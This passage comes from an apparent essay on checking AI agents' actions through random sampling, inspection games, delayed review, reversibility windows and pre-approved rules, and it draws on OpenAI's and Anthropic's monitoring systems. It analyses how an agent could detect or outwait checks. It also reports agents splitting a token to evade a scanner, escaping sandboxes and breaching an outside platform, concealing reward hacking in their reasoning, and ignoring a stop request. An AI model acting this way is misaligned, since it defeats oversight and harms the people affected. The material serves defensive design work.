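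The 1.1% limit also assumes a steady harm rate, which is a big assumption for software that changes often. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a higher one, which is 8.2% with the company's settings. Hryniewicz reports that this limit corresponds to an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. The demon does no harm for 100 actions, until full inspection ends, and then does only harm. A 10% sample catches it at the tenth harmful action on average, after nine have gone through, and nine is 8.2% of the 110 actions.

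Hryniewicz considers this unrealistic for factories, where products can't detect inspection. An agent might detect it. If each check in step 1 makes the agent wait 2 minutes, a request that goes through at once is a sign that sampling has begun.

### When an agent adapts to the checks

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, originally for arms control, where inspectors can't visit every site and a country may want to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which now also covers auditing and environmental monitoring. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who gains from breaking a rule without being caught.

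The inspector has to be unpredictable. If the company always checks every third action, an agent that notices the pattern can do something harmful right after a check without risk. Choosing 3 actions at random from each block of 10 is better, but once the agent has seen three checks, it knows that the rest of the block won't be checked. Giving each action an independent 30% chance of being checked removes the pattern but makes the reviewers' workload less even.

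A fixed quota has the same weakness over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a set number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, while the inspectee counts them. With one inspection, two periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of only one third, because using the inspection then leaves the second period free for cheating. Similarly, if reviewers finish their daily quota at three o'clock, an agent that can count the reviews can misbehave unchecked for the rest of the day.

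A company can disclose its sampling rate while keeping secret which actions it will check. Von Stengel shows that an inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule, using something like a roulette wheel to decide each inspection. The inspectee then obeys for as long as inspections remain. Without a commitment, an inspector who believes everyone is obeying has no reason to keep inspecting, and the inspectee knows this. A company that gradually cuts its checks after months of clean results is in the same position as that inspector.

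The records also have to be made final before anyone learns which ones the reviewers will read. Otherwise an agent, or the person running it, could tidy up just the selected records. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a method for rival countries to check each other's AI data centres without revealing secrets. Monitoring devices record all the work and give the verifier a signed hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. The verifier picks records at random only after receiving the hashes. The operator must then produce records that match the hashes, inside a secure environment that reveals only what both sides agreed to.

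A fingerprint proves that a record hasn't changed since it was made, but not that the record was accurate. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for outsourced computing. A computer returns its answer with a compact record of the intermediate steps, and a verifier recomputes a random selection of them. This catches a computer that skipped steps. A malicious one could do every step correctly and then report a different answer, so the verifier must sometimes redo the whole job to check the answer. Similarly, an agent that writes its own log could leave out an action, and no sample from that log would include it. The software that runs the agent's tools should therefore write the log instead.

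### When sampling deters harm

If an inspectee weighs gains against losses, sampling can prevent violations that it would rarely catch. Suppose an agent that does something harmful either gains from it or, if caught, loses the gain and pays a penalty. Von Stengel's condition, adjusted for checks that sometimes miss, is that violating doesn't pay if

**f × q > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)**

When f × q is 27%, the penalty must be more than 2.7 times the gain to deter the agent. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, as it would with data it has already copied, the penalty must be more than 3.7 times the gain. In this model, cancelling the harmful action without a further penalty never deters the agent, because getting caught leaves it no worse off than if it had behaved.

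False alarms weaken deterrence by punishing agents that behave. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection games that include both false alarms and missed violations. If reviewers wrongly condemn 10% of the harmless actions they check, and these receive the same penalty as harmful ones, the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 2.7 times the gain to about 3 times. Cankaya notes that a mismatched fingerprint could come from cheating or from a random hardware fault, so a cheater who can plausibly blame the hardware has less to fear.

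It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI systems. A fine can't deter a program with no money, and many agents stop running when their task ends, before anyone can punish them. But training can produce something like deterrence without any calculation by the model. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a model has an incentive to do something if training makes it more likely to do it. They trained a small model to write code while another model decided whether to flag its work, and adjusted the rewards of both during training. This reduced false claims of success and similar "hallucinations" by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tested. In their analysis, stronger penalties also make auditing less worthwhile because the auditor finds fewer problems, which creates the same temptation to stop inspecting that von Stengel's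 commitment is meant to remove.

Telling a model about the checks can make it less likely to comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing assistants. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt only stated the requirement, but 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. When the prompt described a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, the model again complied every time. Five of the twelve models complied every time despite the weak enforcement. In one condition, news that another company had been fined raised compliance by Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92%.

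Some models therefore respond to audit rates much as the theory predicts, and a company that announces a low sampling rate might get worse behaviour than one that just states the rule. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, though, so the percentages are rough. The fines also fell on the company, so the experiment shows that models will weigh costs to their employer, not that they would avoid harm for fear of what might happen to themselves.

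Models can also be bad at the calculation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated AI sellers in an online market that penalised them only when complaints rose above a set allowance. A model told to lie just enough to stay within the allowance couldn't judge the amount and lied far too much, which ruined its reputation. A perfectly rational liar would have done better. Deterrence that relies on the agent calculating carefully may therefore fail even when honesty is the better choice.

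It is safer to choose the sampling rate based on what the checks would detect and to treat deterrence as a possible bonus, because random checks find recurring harm whether or not the agent cares about being caught. Deterrence is weakest against an action that would put the agent beyond punishment, such as disabling the monitor. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements under which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time. For an action like disabling the monitor, that time may be only a few seconds.

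## Letting actions run and checking them afterwards

A company can let each action run immediately and check it later, so that its agents don't have to wait. The agents in the running example would then keep their full speed of 20 actions an hour, instead of at most 12 with a 2-minute human check before every action. However, harmful actions would take effect before anyone had judged them, and the agent may take several more in the meantime.

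The process has four steps:

1. The software that runs the agent's tools records the action, along with whatever someone would need to undo it, such as the old contents of a file. It then runs the action.
2. The record joins a queue while the agent carries on working.
3. A person or a program judges the action.
4. After a bad verdict, someone stops the agent, reverses the action or repairs the damage.

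Suppose an agent shares a folder of contracts with the wrong client. Suspending the agent keeps it from sharing another folder. Revoking the client's access reverses the action, but the client may already have downloaded the contracts. The company would then have to repair the damage, perhaps by asking the client to delete the files and warning the people named in them. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. If a reviewer halts a transfer between two accounts after the withdrawal but before the deposit, someone has to complete it by hand.

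### Faster agents, same amount of checking

Later checking helps most when work comes in bursts. Suppose agents take 2,000 actions in two hours and then have no more work that day. Ten reviewers need 6 hours and 40 minutes to check all the actions. With blocking checks, the agents would need about that long too, because they couldn't act faster than the reviewers approved. With later checks, the agents finish in two hours and the reviewers finish checking later in the day.

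The reviewers have 4,000 minutes of work whether they check actions before or after the actions run. To check every action, the company still has to keep N × T below c on average, which it can't do if the agents take 1,000 actions an hour all day. After one hour, a new action joins a queue of 700, so its verdict arrives about 2 hours and 20 minutes later, and the delay keeps growing. If the reviewers took the newest action first, some verdicts would arrive within minutes, but the reviewers would never reach the other 70% of actions, so the company would be checking only a non-random sample.

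Running an action before a fast automated check, such as one that takes 1.4 seconds, would save almost no time and give up the chance to prevent harm. Later checking makes more sense for human review and for automated investigations that take minutes.

### How far an agent gets before the verdict

The number of further actions an agent takes before the verdict on an earlier one is its **exposure**:

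**exposure = the agent's rate × the verdict delay**

If a verdict takes 30 minutes, an agent that performs 20 actions an hour will perform 10 more before the verdict arrives. Across all 50 agents, about 500 actions are awaiting a verdict at any moment. The table shows the exposure of a single agent at its current speed and at ten times that speed.

| Verdict delay | 20 actions an hour | 200 actions an hour |
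|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 12 minutes | 4 | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 100 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 400 |

These are counts of actions, most of which may be harmless. The 10 actions after an agent makes a single mistake are probably fine, but if an attacker has taken control of the agent, all 10 could be harmful, and one could do more damage than the other nine combined.

Reviewers also miss things. Suppose every action by a hijacked agent is harmful, and each check recognises harm with an independent probability q. On average, the first action that a reviewer recognises as harmful is number 1 ÷ q, and the agent keeps going until that verdict arrives. The total is therefore

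**harmful actions before the stop = 1 ÷ q + rate × delay**

With a 30-minute delay, that is about 11 actions if q is 90% and about 17 if q is 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. The delay has to include the time it takes to stop the agent, since finding a bad action doesn't prevent more of them until someone responds.

A company can instead cap the exposure and let the agents' speed adjust. The software counts each agent's unjudged actions and pauses the agent when the count reaches k. By Little's law, the agent's rate then can't exceed k ÷ delay, so a limit of 5 with a 30-minute delay allows at most 10 actions an hour.

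Even a limit of one unchecked action need not slow an agent if a reviewer is free. An agent in the example takes 3 minutes to prepare its next action, and a reviewer can check the last one in 2. The agent keeps its full rate of 20 actions an hour and never takes a second action before the first has passed. A blocking check by the same reviewer would limit it to 12 an hour. With only ten reviewers for 50 agents, though, each agent would still drop to 6 an hour.

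Besanson builds a similar limit into SARC. An agent can't begin its next cycle until the software has run every rule that applies after an action. Those rules are meant to be quick programs, so the wait should be short. But for less serious violations, the software may only log the problem or slow the agent down instead of stopping it, so the same violation can happen again.

### The uncertified window

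*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a formal version of the gap between an action and its verdict. It considers AI systems that rewrite themselves, so the check applies to each new version of the system rather than to each action. Let τ be the time the check takes. The system is "unstalled" if the new version starts producing output before the check has finished. The theorem is that an unstalled system always runs without a verdict for a window of at least τ.

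In the one-line proof, the new version starts running no later than the check starts, and the check takes τ. This starting condition is slightly stronger than the definition of "unstalled", which also covers a version that starts halfway through the check and so has a window only half as long. Either way, the theorem adds almost nothing to the arithmetic, which already implies that a verdict can't arrive sooner than T. It also gives no rate of actions, so a company can't use it to work out how much happens in the window.

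Gumbau Mezquita also proves, as a corollary, that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every system that is free to rewrite itself into any program, whether its next version will be safe. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). So there is no general way to cover the window by prediction instead of waiting.

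This is a claim about all possible systems, and a company may still be able to judge a particular change to a particular agent. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a real system goes wrong in its window is an empirical question.

The paper also says that only stalling removes the window, meaning that the system halts until the verdict arrives. This seems too strict for a company that updates its own agents. If testing a new model takes eight hours and the company switches all 50 agents to it first, the untested version will take 8,000 actions. The company could avoid this by keeping the old version running during the test. Only a system that overwrites itself as it runs lacks that choice. Waiting also solves only the timing problem, because a check that tests the wrong behaviour will pass a dangerous version however long it takes.

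### How long an action stays reversible

Whether a 30-minute delay is acceptable depends on how long the action remains reversible. The table compares four actions, with one verdict arriving after 12 minutes and another after two hours.

| Action | What closes the window | Bad verdict after 12 minutes | Bad verdict after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Later work that builds on the edit | Restore the old version | Restore it, then redo the work that relied on the edit |
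| Sending an email | Delivery, usually within seconds | Send a correction | Send a correction, though the recipient may have acted |
| Making a payment that the bank holds for 30 minutes | The end of the hold | Cancel the payment | Ask the recipient to return the money |
| Exposing private data | The first copy that an outsider makes | Close the leak and assume some copies exist | Close the leak and assume more copies exist |

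Version control keeps every earlier version of a file, so in principle an edit can always be undone. In practice, undoing it gets harder as the agent adds work that depends on it. The difficulty depends more on how many actions the agent has taken since the edit than on how much time has passed. If the agent works ten times as fast, dependent work builds up ten times as quickly, which leaves less time to catch a bad edit while it is still easy to undo and puts more work at risk if the check comes late.

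The Meta agent's data leak lasted two hours. Catching it after 12 minutes would have shortened it by 90%, but might not have reduced the harm, because a single copy made in the first minute may be enough to cause it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which even a quick reversal came too late. A model working on a public contest in training small language models was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It got around its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and posted them to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it and used the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, and a model from another developer also built on it. This method was harmless and useful, but a leaked password would have spread in the same way.

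The model had needed an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox. Checking its steps during that hour, even after each one had run, could have stopped it before anything became public. Later checks can therefore prevent an irreversible action when the agent has to do suspicious things first, but not when it acts in a single step, such as writing and sending an email.

### Giving reviewers more time

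A company can't always shorten the delay, but it can often make the reversibility window longer.

One way to make actions reversible is to take **snapshots**, which are saved copies of a system's state. The software can save one before each risky action, and someone can restore it if a later check finds a problem. But restoring a shared system also erases the good work done since the snapshot. If all 50 agents write to one database, going back 30 minutes erases about 500 actions. If each agent works on its own copy, and the software merges that copy into the main database only after the checks, going back erases about 10 actions. The company has to store snapshots where the agents have no permission to delete them, and restoring a snapshot can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

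**Staged release** limits how many people an action reaches before it has been checked. If an agent changes a price in an online shop with 10,000 customers, the software could show the new price to 100 of them for the first 30 minutes, and to everyone else once the check finds no problem. A mistake caught in that time would reach only 1% of customers. Staged release suits changes that affect many people, but it doesn't help with a message to one person. A small first group may also not reveal a rare fault. If a change breaks the checkout for 1 customer in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 will run into the problem.

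The company could also **hold outward effects**. Agents work freely inside its systems, but emails, payments and public posts go into an outbox, and the software releases each one once it passes review. The check blocks the effect while the agent keeps working. If 50 of the 1,000 actions an hour go outside the company, checking them keeps 1.7 reviewers busy. Ten reviewers who took these first could release most of them in little more than 2 minutes each. If a reviewer edits a held email, the edited version is a new action that nobody has checked. For this reason, SARC sends any action a person has changed back through the automated rules before it runs.

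An agent can't always continue while its email sits in the outbox. If the email asks a supplier for a price, the agent can't place the order until the answer comes. But the software can suspend only the steps that depend on the email and let the others run. In a 12-minute hold, the agent would normally take four actions. If three concern other suppliers and one books a delivery for this order, only the booking has to wait. If the reviewer rejects the email, the software discards the pending booking, so nobody has to cancel a delivery.

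It is hard to work out which steps depend on which. Software can easily detect that one step uses a file another step produced, but not that the model's choice of a step depended on the email going out. A language model reads the conversation so far before each new request, so in principle everything after the held email could depend on it. A cautious rule would hold any step that involves the same customer, file or account as the email. This would delay some harmless steps and still miss some dependencies, but it seems much better than stopping the agent completely.

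### How OpenAI checks its own agents

OpenAI has published more than most companies about checking agents after they act. Its early system for monitoring internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed about 1,000 conversations that raised alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. Many came from employees deliberately testing the monitor. No conversation outside these tests reached the highest severity. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but a fairly weak test, since employees can report only what they notice.

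OpenAI then found that judging actions one at a time wasn't enough for models that work for hours or days. In one case, a scanner blocked a model's command because it contained an authentication token, a secret code that grants access to a system. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the command ran, so the complete token never reached the scanner. A blocking check immediately shows an agent what it can't get past, which can help a persistent agent find a way around. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole course of the agent's work. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alert was false.

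OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating therefore seems partly due to luck, and a later check would have helped little if the command had worked.

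A much more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on that evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, so the speed of its checks made no difference.

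OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that the company has built since then, with four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports how they work:

- **Activation probes** are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest.
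- **A reviewing model** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- **An investigating agent** reconstructs any suspicious episode and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
- **A further automated investigation**, for sensitive work, compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI sends work from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, directly to the reviewing model without running the probes first. It does the same for its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. The reviewing model checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

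High-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Responders must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, SecurityWeek reported in August. If each of these stages took the full time allowed, an agent could work for 75 minutes before anyone stopped it, not counting the time the automated review takes. In the running example, the agent would take 25 actions in that time, and an agent ten times as fast would take 250. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, which removes the wait for human responders.

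Detection and review were much faster in the one real incident with published times. In September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. An agent in the example would take 6 actions in those 18 minutes. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the containment.

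OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. That would have left plenty of time to prevent the breach, but the agents would still have spent about half an hour outside the sandbox. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after studying the July incident.

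Coverage has also widened. Diario TI reports that by late October, OpenAI monitored all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every reinforcement learning run and evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools. Outside testers Rein and Kaufman (2026) had found gaps in the monitoring as it stood in July, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

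OpenAI has a reason unrelated to speed for preferring later checks in training. If a model gets a lower reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. This avoids rewarding the model for evading the monitor, but it also means developers have to correct the misconduct in some other way.

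NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases from customers' agents to its own human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the software pauses the conversation and shows the user what to review. Business customers can also route alerts to their own security teams, but they have to provide the reviewers themselves. Unless the software has already paused the agent, it can keep acting until someone reads the alert.

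## Approving classes of action in advance

Sampling and later checks still require people to judge actions one at a time. With **advance approval**, a person judges a class of actions once and writes the decision as a rule. Software then tests each new action against the rule, and actions in the class run without individual review.

### From single actions to rules

Suppose the company in the running example pays many small invoices. A manager could approve this class:

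| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool | Send a payment |
| Target | 40 suppliers on a list that agents can't edit |
| Amount | Up to €500 per payment |
| Rate | Up to €20,000 a day across all agents |
| Expiry | 31 March |

A program tests a €300 payment by looking up one name and comparing a few numbers. Besanson estimates that this takes tens of milliseconds at most, so the agent barely waits.

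If 90% of the company's 1,000 actions an hour fall in approved classes, people have to check the other 100. That is 200 minutes of work, so the human load drops from 33.3 reviewers to 3.3. In general, if a is the share of actions approved in advance, the team keeps up only if

**(1 − a) × N × T + rule work ≤ c**

where rule work is the number of people kept busy writing and revising rules. Leaving that aside, the ten reviewers can keep up once rules cover 70% of actions.

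T may also rise, because rules tend to cover the actions that are easiest to judge. If the remaining 100 actions an hour take 4 minutes each, they need 6.7 reviewers. The number of actions left to review still grows with the agents' speed. If the agents became ten times as fast, 10% of their actions would be 1,000 an hour, which would again need 33.3 reviewers even at 2 minutes each.

The time needed to write and maintain rules depends on the number of rules, not the number of actions they cover. A rule that takes 3 hours to write and test takes as much time as 90 checks. If it covers 50 actions an hour, it saves that much time in under two hours, but if it covers one action a day, that takes three months. Forty rules that each need an hour of revision a month would take up about a quarter of one person's time.

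These savings are worth having only if the rules keep harmful actions out of the approved classes. Suppose 10 actions an hour are harmful and reviewers recognise 90% of those they see. If 7 of the 10 fall outside the approved classes, reviewers catch 6.3 an hour. If the rules sort actions no better than chance, only 1 falls outside, and reviewers catch 0.9. If reviewers instead checked 300 actions at random, they would catch 2.7.

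### Why a stored approval can go wrong

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out a principle they named **complete mediation**, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. They also warned designers to be sceptical of saving time by storing the results of earlier checks, because the system must update those results whenever the authority changes.

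Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply the principle to agents, arguing that software should decide on authorisation at each tool call instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start. Advance approval can meet that standard, since a program still tests every action. But the rule relies on a human judgement made earlier, which is safe only while the circumstances that justified it still hold, and the program can detect changes only in the facts it checks.

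Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what a system permits and refusing everything else. If the list omits a harmless action, the system refuses it and a user soon complains, whereas a harmful action left off a list of prohibitions is allowed, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### How current systems store approvals

Claude Code's auto mode uses a tiered allowlist, according to Anthropic's account of the design. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do commands that the user has allowed by rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because someone can review them later through version control and undo mistakes. Everything else, including most shell commands and any edits outside the folder, goes to a classifier.

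The order in which software checks its rules also matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out requirements for a harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools. A harness should apply prohibitions first, and no later step should turn a refusal into a permission. Otherwise an old "always allow" can override a newer prohibition. Applying prohibitions first is harder than it looks, since the harness built for the paper doesn't yet do it. The paper also requires that permissions written in a project's files take effect only after the user chooses to trust that folder, so that downloading someone else's project doesn't silently give an agent more power.

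A more formal design is the signed mandate. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, models it on the civil-law contract by which one person authorises another to act for them. A mandate names the person giving the authority, the agent receiving it and the period of validity, and it carries the person's digital signature. It contains a list of grants, each with four parts:

- a tool
- limits on the tool's inputs, such as a range of amounts
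- an optional quota, such as a total spend
- an instruction to run the action automatically, ask a person to confirm it, or forbid it

A separate program checks each of the agent's tool calls and refuses any that no valid grant covers. It makes this decision without using a language model. An agent may pass authority to another agent only by narrowing it, so an action that needed confirmation can't become automatic further down the chain. The person can also revoke a mandate. The program refuses an action if its list of revocations is too old to show whether the authority still exists.

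Racioppi keeps the language for writing limits simple so that the program can explain each decision in one line per condition. This makes mandates easy to audit but restricts what people can express in them. Racioppi is still building the system and has not measured its speed or how many real permissions fit the language.

### Classes drawn too wide

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

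Most of these rules seem to have permitted nearly anything. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which are programs that run code, such as `python`. An interpreter rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people who wrote rules wrote one of these two kinds. If they are shares of the rule-writers, nearly half did.

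About 62% of users had turned off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. People who write rules to escape constant prompts have a reason to write broad ones, because broad rules remove more prompts. Auto mode now ignores rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run and keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that allows code formatters. Anthropic accepts that its list of overly broad rules will never be complete.

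Software can help find permissions that are broader than necessary. *Aletheia* (2026) tests rules written for coding agents by removing one requested permission and letting the agent attempt the task without it. If the finished program still works, the permission probably wasn't needed, so the tool flags the rule. This works only for tasks with a reliable test of success, and a permission that one task doesn't need may be essential for another.

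### Changes between approval and use

An approved action can become harmful while it waits to run. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with several sessions that share a protected file:

1. One session reads the file and asks for approval to write a new version.
2. Before it gets an answer, another session gets approval and saves its own changes.
3. The software then releases the first session's approved write, which overwrites the newer changes.

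Nobody had revoked the approval. The software rechecked the requester, the target file, the type of operation and whether the permissions had changed, but not whether the file was still the version the first session had read. The demonstration is a single run, so it proves that the fault can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

The software has to compare the versions and write the file in one indivisible step. Otherwise, another session could save the file between the comparison and the write.

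Approvals can also be withdrawn before an action takes effect, as when a manager cancels the approval for a software release that an agent has already prepared. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking the authority again at the moment the action takes effect. The check covers whether the approval is still valid, whether the facts behind it still hold, and whether the request is the one the person approved. In tests with LangChain, a common framework for building agents, the check blocked 28 unauthorized writes across 23 runs. The ordinary software carried out those writes. A more careful model couldn't have prevented them, because the model had no turn between the change in authority and the write.

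Standing rules have the same weakness, and it lasts much longer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) names "checked once, trusted forever" as a recurring cause of security flaws. One example is software that checks an add-on's signature only at installation.

An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can last. Suppose the company's supplier rule covers 400 payments a day, and a criminal takes over one supplier's account details at a random time. If someone reviews the rule every 30 working days, the problem lasts 15 working days on average, and the agents make 6,000 payments under the rule in that time. With a review every 5 working days, they make 1,000. Only some of these payments would go to the criminal, but nobody would be checking which. More frequent reviews add to the work of maintaining the rules, so they make most sense for classes of action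 whose circumstances change quickly.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. An agent diagnosing a failed software release may select a version of the software that nobody has reviewed, and it may direct customers to the selected version. But if it selects an unreviewed version, someone must review that version before the agent directs customers to it.

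In a safe run, the agent selects a version, records a review and then directs customers to that version. In an unsafe run, it skips the review. The last action is identical in both, so a rule that checks only the current action must either block the safe run or allow the unsafe one. Making the rule narrower doesn't help, because whether the agent recorded a review is in its history, which the rule doesn't check.

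Zhu and Wang's remedy applies to the goals an agent sets itself. A person first approves the overall task in a structured form, including the states it must never reach. When the agent wants to pursue a new subgoal, it must submit a structured description, and a program checks whether every sequence of actions the subgoal permits stays within the approved task. The agent's written explanation does not count towards approval. In the unsafe run, the agent tries to replace its goal with getting the live site to respond, which leaves out the review. The program rejects the change before any customers are affected. It checks each action again just before the action takes effect.

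The system prevented every forbidden result in 48 test cases where the agent's plan had drifted, and it completed all 48 matching harmless cases. A simpler system used for comparison, which checked only the sequence of actions, let through every action in 11 cases where the problem was something other than the sequence, such as an out-of-date approval or access to too many accounts. These results are good, but the setting was limited because every case used actions and states that Zhu and Wang had already described in a formal vocabulary. Someone would have to write that description for the company's real work.

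Quotas are a simpler defence when the harm depends on the total amount. An agent that needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more can avoid the check by placing two orders of €30,000, but a limit on the daily total would stop the second. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because if each of the 50 agents had its own €20,000 daily allowance, they could spend €1 million a day without breaking a rule. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get their authority and found that limits on accumulated actions were one of the two main unsolved problems.

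### Intentions that no rule captures

An Anthropic engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, though the engineer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule permitting agents to delete old branches would have allowed this, and a rule forbidding such deletions would have blocked the agent even if the engineer had meant the branches on the server.

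Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, distinguish whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. A program can determine whether a payment was under budget, but it can only estimate what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can definitively confirm that estimate even afterwards, because people's feedback depends on how things turned out. This is slightly overstated, since an engineer whose shared branches were deleted can usually say whether they asked for that, although the answer comes too late to serve as a rule.

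They also object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. The standard uses cryptography to tie an agent's purchase to limits that a person authorised, such as the amount, the merchant and the time. Those limits can be verified, but the name suggests that the software has verified what the person wanted. Racioppi makes the same concession about mandates: "constraints bound *authority*, not *judgment*".

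Following the rules can leave the user worse off. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent has permission to pay a deposit on a rented flat and send the required documents. After it pays, the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. The security software correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a recovery step to each permission, so that permission to pay comes with a way to undo or limit the damage if the rest of the task fails.

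Written instructions don't solve the problem either, because software may not enforce them. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules that developers wrote in plain language for Claude Code with the controls that could enforce them. Developers often want rules that the permission system can't represent, and they have to work out for themselves what to do about those rules.

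### What happened when users wrote their own rules

Yan's experiment of August 2026 directly tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than case-by-case approval. The 34 people described earlier approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. For another 44 people, a model allowed 8 of the actions and referred the other 10 to them, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. The remaining 35 set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. None of the 113 participants worked in the software industry.

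| | Person decides every action | Model refers some to the person | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model's referrals (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not clearly save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

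Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more and gave all of them the rules, which could have distorted the comparison. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than case-by-case approval. The interval was wide (9.8 to 40.2 points) because only 16 of those people had written rules.

The rules mostly failed because participants usually put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the request, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who decided every action. Of the 148 such actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

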